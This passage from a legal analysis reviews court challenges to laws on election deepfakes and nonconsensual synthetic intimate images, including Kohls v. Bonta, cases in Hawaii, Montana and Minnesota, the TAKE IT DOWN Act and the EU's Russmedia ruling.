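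A state law can also fail before a court considers free speech, because Section 230's protection for platforms that host users' posts overrides conflicting state laws. That protection covers only information that someone else provides, so a company whose own chatbot makes an image has a weaker claim to it.

| Rule | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based restrictions; compelled statements outside commerce | A compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it |
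| Intermediate scrutiny | Restrictions that do not depend on the message | An important interest and a reasonably close fit |
| Factual commercial disclosure | Uncontroversial facts about a company's own product | A reasonable link to a legitimate interest and no undue burden |
| Section 230 | State laws that hold platforms liable for users' posts | Nothing it shows can save a conflicting state law |

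### *Kohls v. Bonta*

In July 2024 the satirist Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign advertisement in which Kamala Harris, voiced by AI, called herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Its title included the word "parody". Elon Musk shared the video in a post that drew over 100 million views, and California's governor replied that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal. On 17 September the governor signed two bills on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued the same day.

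The first, AB 2839, prohibited people from knowingly and maliciously distributing election material that falsely showed a candidate doing or saying something, if the material seemed authentic and was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances. This ban applied for 120 days before an election. Anyone who received the material could sue. Satire was exempt only if it carried a disclaimer at least as large as the largest other text in the video.

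Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked California's AB 2839 in October 2024 and ruled against it in August 2025. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest, citing robocalls that imitated President Biden and told people not to vote. But it found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. The court also found that the law went well beyond defamation, since it required no actual harm and let almost anyone sue.

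The court thought California had less restrictive options. California could rely on existing laws against defamation and invasion of privacy, limit lawsuits to candidates who had suffered harm, prohibit only demonstrably false statements about things like when and where to vote, or encourage fact-checking. The state's expert replied that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for governments to counter. The experiments on warnings give this reply some support, because a fake can keep part of its influence on people who know it is fake. But the state had the burden of proof, and the court found no substantial evidence that the alternatives would fail.

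The court also found the law too vague. Whether a fake harms a candidate can depend on who watches it, and the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video.

The satire exemption failed because of the label it required. In many videos the disclaimer would have filled the whole screen, and the court said that a mandatory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke". The disclaimer had to be at least as large as the largest text in the video. If a video's largest caption fits 16 characters on a line and each line takes up an eighth of the screen's height, the sentence "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody" needs four lines, or half the screen.

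California suggested saving the exemption by deleting the size rule. The court refused because the law would then have required labels on satire but not on more harmful, seriously deceptive material.

In its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), the court left room for some election labels, saying that labelling requirements might be valid "if narrowly tailored enough". A rule requiring a short label on all deceptive AI-made election advertisements would stand a better chance in court than AB 2839 did. But the small banners that courts are more likely to accept also seem to change viewers' beliefs less than a separate warning screen does, so legislators have little room to write a rule that is both valid and effective.

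The injunction against AB 2839 protects only the named plaintiffs. California could in theory enforce the law against others, who would presumably raise the same arguments.

### Why California's platform law failed

The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove some election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report and to label others. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, the challengers argued that the law would push platforms to censor themselves and that it treated them as publishers of their users' content. The state answered that the law covered lies that cause "specific tangible harms".

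Mendez ruled in August 2025 that Section 230 overrode AB 2655. "No parts of the statute are severable because the entire statute is preempted," the judge said, as quoted in Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). The ruling therefore struck down the labelling duty as well as the removal duty, which the court confirmed in its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025). The court did not decide whether the law also violated the First Amendment, because the state agreed not to enforce it against providers of online services, according to a court document published by ADF Media (2025).

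California appealed in September 2025. The plaintiffs' lawyers list the case as open in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), where the latest document is their March 2026 brief. In it, they defend the Section 230 ruling and argue that AB 2655 would fail under the First Amendment even if that ruling were reversed.

If the ruling stands, states will have little power to make platforms remove or label election deepfakes. Platforms might make a similar argument against California's duty to show provenance data. The state could answer that this duty only requires platforms to pass on information already in the file and does not make them liable for what a user said.

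Congress has more freedom because it can limit an immunity it created. The NO FAKES bill also relies on Section 230's exception for intellectual property. Satirists could still challenge such a law under the First Amendment.

### Similar rulings in Hawaii and Montana

On 30 January 2026, a court struck down Hawaii's disclaimer requirement for election advertisements that showed someone doing or saying something that never happened. The disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout the video, in letters as large as the largest text. If the maker had altered existing material, a citation also had to direct viewers to the original. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website that had also sued California, brought the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes the ruling.

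Hawaii's own expert agreed that media literacy training would help voters but said it would cost more than a ban. The court replied that a state may not restrict speech merely because doing so is more efficient. It also objected that people had to guess whether their material created a "risk" of changing someone's vote.

The plaintiffs pointed out that Hawaii already had an election fraud law against knowingly publishing false information about a candidate's withdrawal. If the mayoral candidate in the fake withdrawal video were running in Hawaii, that law might help her more than a labelling law, because it targets a specific, checkable lie and applies whether or not AI made the video. However, it would not cover a fake that showed her insulting voters.

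Montana required disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). A political committee sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and the state opened an investigation. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* reports that on 16 September 2026 a federal court blocked enforcement against the committee and its treasurer. The court found that the law restricted speech based on its content and viewpoint and was too broad for its purpose. As in California, the law still formally applies to everyone else.

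These cases share a drafting problem that legislators could partly fix. A rule that covers only negative fakes is viewpoint-based, which legislators could avoid by covering all realistic fakes in election advertisements. The broader rule would still be content-based, however, and would require labels on more speech.

### Hidden marks and commercial speech

A provenance requirement should be easier to defend than a visible-label requirement, because a provenance mark describes the company's own product and leaves the picture essentially unchanged for the viewer. A court might therefore apply the more lenient test for factual commercial disclosures.

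In a related dispute, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, is considering xAI's challenge to a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. A lower court refused to block the law. The state argues that it serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

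Another recent ruling suggests the court may not treat all compelled disclosures alike. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that in November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and financial risks from climate change. If the difference is that companies know some facts directly and must estimate others, requirements to mark synthetic media would be easier to defend, because a company knows whether its tool made a picture.

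The argument is less convincing for a hobbyist who publishes a modified image model for free. California's marking duty now appears to cover such hobbyists, but a court might treat their code as non-commercial speech and apply a stricter test.

### X's challenge in Minnesota

Minnesota makes it a crime to knowingly distribute deceptive synthetic media in the 90 days before an election with intent to influence voters, as AI for Lawyers' *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota* explains. X Corp., which runs the social network X, argues that the law violates the First and Fourteenth Amendments and conflicts with Section 230.

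In July 2025 the trial court paused the constitutional claims while an appeals court considered an earlier challenge by Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson. It let the Section 230 claim continue, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December Judge Laura Provinzino ruled that X had no standing to bring that claim because X had not shown that the law threatened it. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes the finding that X's filings did not show that it ever distributes deepfakes intending to influence an election. X's lawyer had admitted this in court.

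This reasoning also limits how Minnesota can enforce the law. If a platform breaks the law only when it shares its users' aim of influencing an election, ordinary hosting is not a crime, and prosecutors would have to pursue the person who posted the fake. Goldman (2025), in *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*, quotes a passage in which the judge relied on X's terms of service, which make clear that X does not endorse the intent of a user who posts a deepfake.

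The earlier challenge did not settle whether the law is constitutional either. On 9 February 2026, the federal appeals court for the region refused to block the law because Franson had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Law360's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026) reports that the court found Franson had standing. Law360's case page for *X Corp. v. Ellison* lists no report on X's lawsuit after December 2025. Minnesota can therefore still enforce its election law, although no court has upheld it against the arguments that succeeded in California.

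### Why consent and privacy changed the result

Laws against sharing private sexual images without consent restrict speech, but several state supreme courts have upheld them. Minnesota's did so in 2020, in a ruling that Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, quotes at length. The court refused to declare such images a new category of unprotected speech, so it applied strict scrutiny and found that the law met that standard.

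The law covered only images made or obtained when the person shown could reasonably expect privacy, and it applied only if the defendant shared the image intentionally and without consent. Its seven exemptions protected journalists, doctors, researchers and commercial artists, among others. Vermont's and Indiana's supreme courts also upheld their states' laws under strict scrutiny. The Illinois Supreme Court used intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that its state's law depended on whether the image was private and shared without consent, not on what the image said.

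Consent and privacy affect several stages of the analysis. The state is protecting a particular person from a specific injury, which is easier to prove than damage to an election. Counter-speech also works much less well, because a woman whose former partner posts her private photograph cannot undo the exposure by speaking, while the mayoral candidate can announce that she is still running. The legal line is clearer too, since a person sharing a nude photograph can ask whether its subject agreed, but nobody can reliably tell whether a joke will harm a candidate's "electoral prospects".

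These rulings concerned real images, so they do not automatically protect laws on synthetic ones. The pupil's yearbook photograph was never private, and a fake nude made from it does not reveal her real body. The state would have to rely more on her lack of consent and the harm to her reputation and safety. That argument seems strong when the fake is realistic and depicts a private person, but it is weaker for a crude caricature of a president, which few people would mistake for a real photograph and which may be political satire.

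### The arguments over the TAKE IT DOWN Act

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged the Act's removal duty in court. A platform would have reason to do so if the FTC tried to fine it. An uploader would have a harder time because platforms can choose to delete lawful material, so the uploader would have to show that the Act caused the deletion.

A challenger could start by contrasting the removal duty with the laws that state courts have upheld. Those laws punish someone only after prosecutors prove intent and lack of consent at trial. The removal duty requires only a complainant's statement and offers no counter-notice. It also lacks the exception for matters of public concern that limits the Act's criminal provisions.

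The Act gives platforms an incentive to delete doubtful images, which could also count against it in court, though the effects of that incentive have not yet been measured. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The Court feared that booksellers would sell only books they had inspected. A platform with two days to judge thousands of requests might likewise delete images when in doubt.

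The government would answer that the duty covers a narrow class of images and protects the same interests in privacy and consent that the state courts recognised. Unlike the bookseller, a platform receives a specific notice and has to act only on a valid request. Removal does not send the uploader to prison. A court hearing before each removal would often come too late for the victim. Section 230 would probably not help the platform, because a later federal law can impose duties that a state cannot.

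The government seems to have the better argument on the Act's basic removal duty, but its case for leaving out an appeal is weaker, and Congress could still add one. A court could block a particular use of the Act, such as a demand to remove a political video, without blocking its use against fake nudes.

### xAI's suit against Minnesota's nudification ban

Minnesota's ban on nudification apps targets the companies behind them. The legislature passed it with only one vote against, and it became law on 7 May 2026. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect. A federal court refused a temporary restraining order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. The ban applies while the case continues, and the state can fine companies that break it, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

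To get a preliminary injunction, a challenger generally has to show that it is likely to win, that it will suffer irreparable harm without one, and that fairness and the public interest favour blocking the law. Minnesota argued that xAI had not shown the first two, according to *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

Judge Donovan Frank cited xAI's delay of nearly three months as strong evidence that the company did not fear irreparable harm. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) also quotes the finding that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". xAI did not dispute that the state has an interest in curbing nudified images. These reasons do not settle whether the ban is constitutional, so xAI could still win.

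Masnick thinks the ban should be struck down because it is far too broad, and that a law limited to AI-generated child abuse material might have survived. He contrasts it with the older Minnesota law, which the state's supreme court upheld largely because of its limits on consent and intent. His objection would be strongest if the ban stopped an adult from making a nude image of herself, or an artist from working with a model who had agreed. The state can answer that a tool provider usually cannot verify consent, and that thousands of people can misuse a tool before any of them can be prosecuted.

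The EU's nudification ban avoids part of this dispute because it covers only material made without consent. Minnesota's legislature could add a similar limit if the state lost the case, but it would then have to decide what proof of consent a company must collect.

### Checks before publication in Europe

European law has moved towards requiring checks on some material before publication. In August 2018 an unknown person posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia. It falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, faster than any of the statutory deadlines requires, but other websites had already copied it.

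On 2 December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that Russmedia had duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The company was a "controller" of the personal data in the advertisement, partly because its terms let it use and distribute users' content for its own commercial purposes. Before publication, the operator of such a marketplace must:

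1. Identify advertisements that contain sensitive personal data, such as information about someone's sex life.
2. Check whether the person placing the advertisement is the person it describes.
3. Refuse to publish it if they are different people, unless the advertiser can show explicit consent or another GDPR exception applies.

The operator must also take security measures to prevent other sites from copying such advertisements. The EU's liability protection for hosts does not exempt it from these duties. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, had recommended a much narrower ruling, with no general duty to check advertisements before publication.

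The ruling is hard to reconcile with the EU rule, now in Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, that bars governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything their users post. The Court said that complying with the GDPR does not amount to general monitoring. That settles the legal question for these marketplaces, but an operator can hardly find the sensitive advertisements without checking every advertisement in some way.

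In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed national courts that had found content illegal to order a host to remove copies of it, along with versions that were essentially the same. Such an order is closer to a stay-down duty, because the host searches for known material and does not have to judge each new post itself.

It is unclear whether the *Russmedia* duties extend to social networks. Many networks also claim broad rights over users' content, which makes the comparison plausible, and a fake nude could count as sensitive data even though it is false. But a marketplace can delay an advertisement for a few hours more easily than a network can delay every post. Suppose a network receives a million images a day, including 100 intimate images posted without consent. A filter that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would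 stop 99 abusive images and about 10,000 lawful ones. People would then have to prove their identity, or someone else's consent, before publishing.

Such a check could stop a classmate's fake of a pupil in Europe before anyone at school saw it. It could also delay a breast cancer patient from posting a photograph of her own scars and require her to identify herself to the platform.
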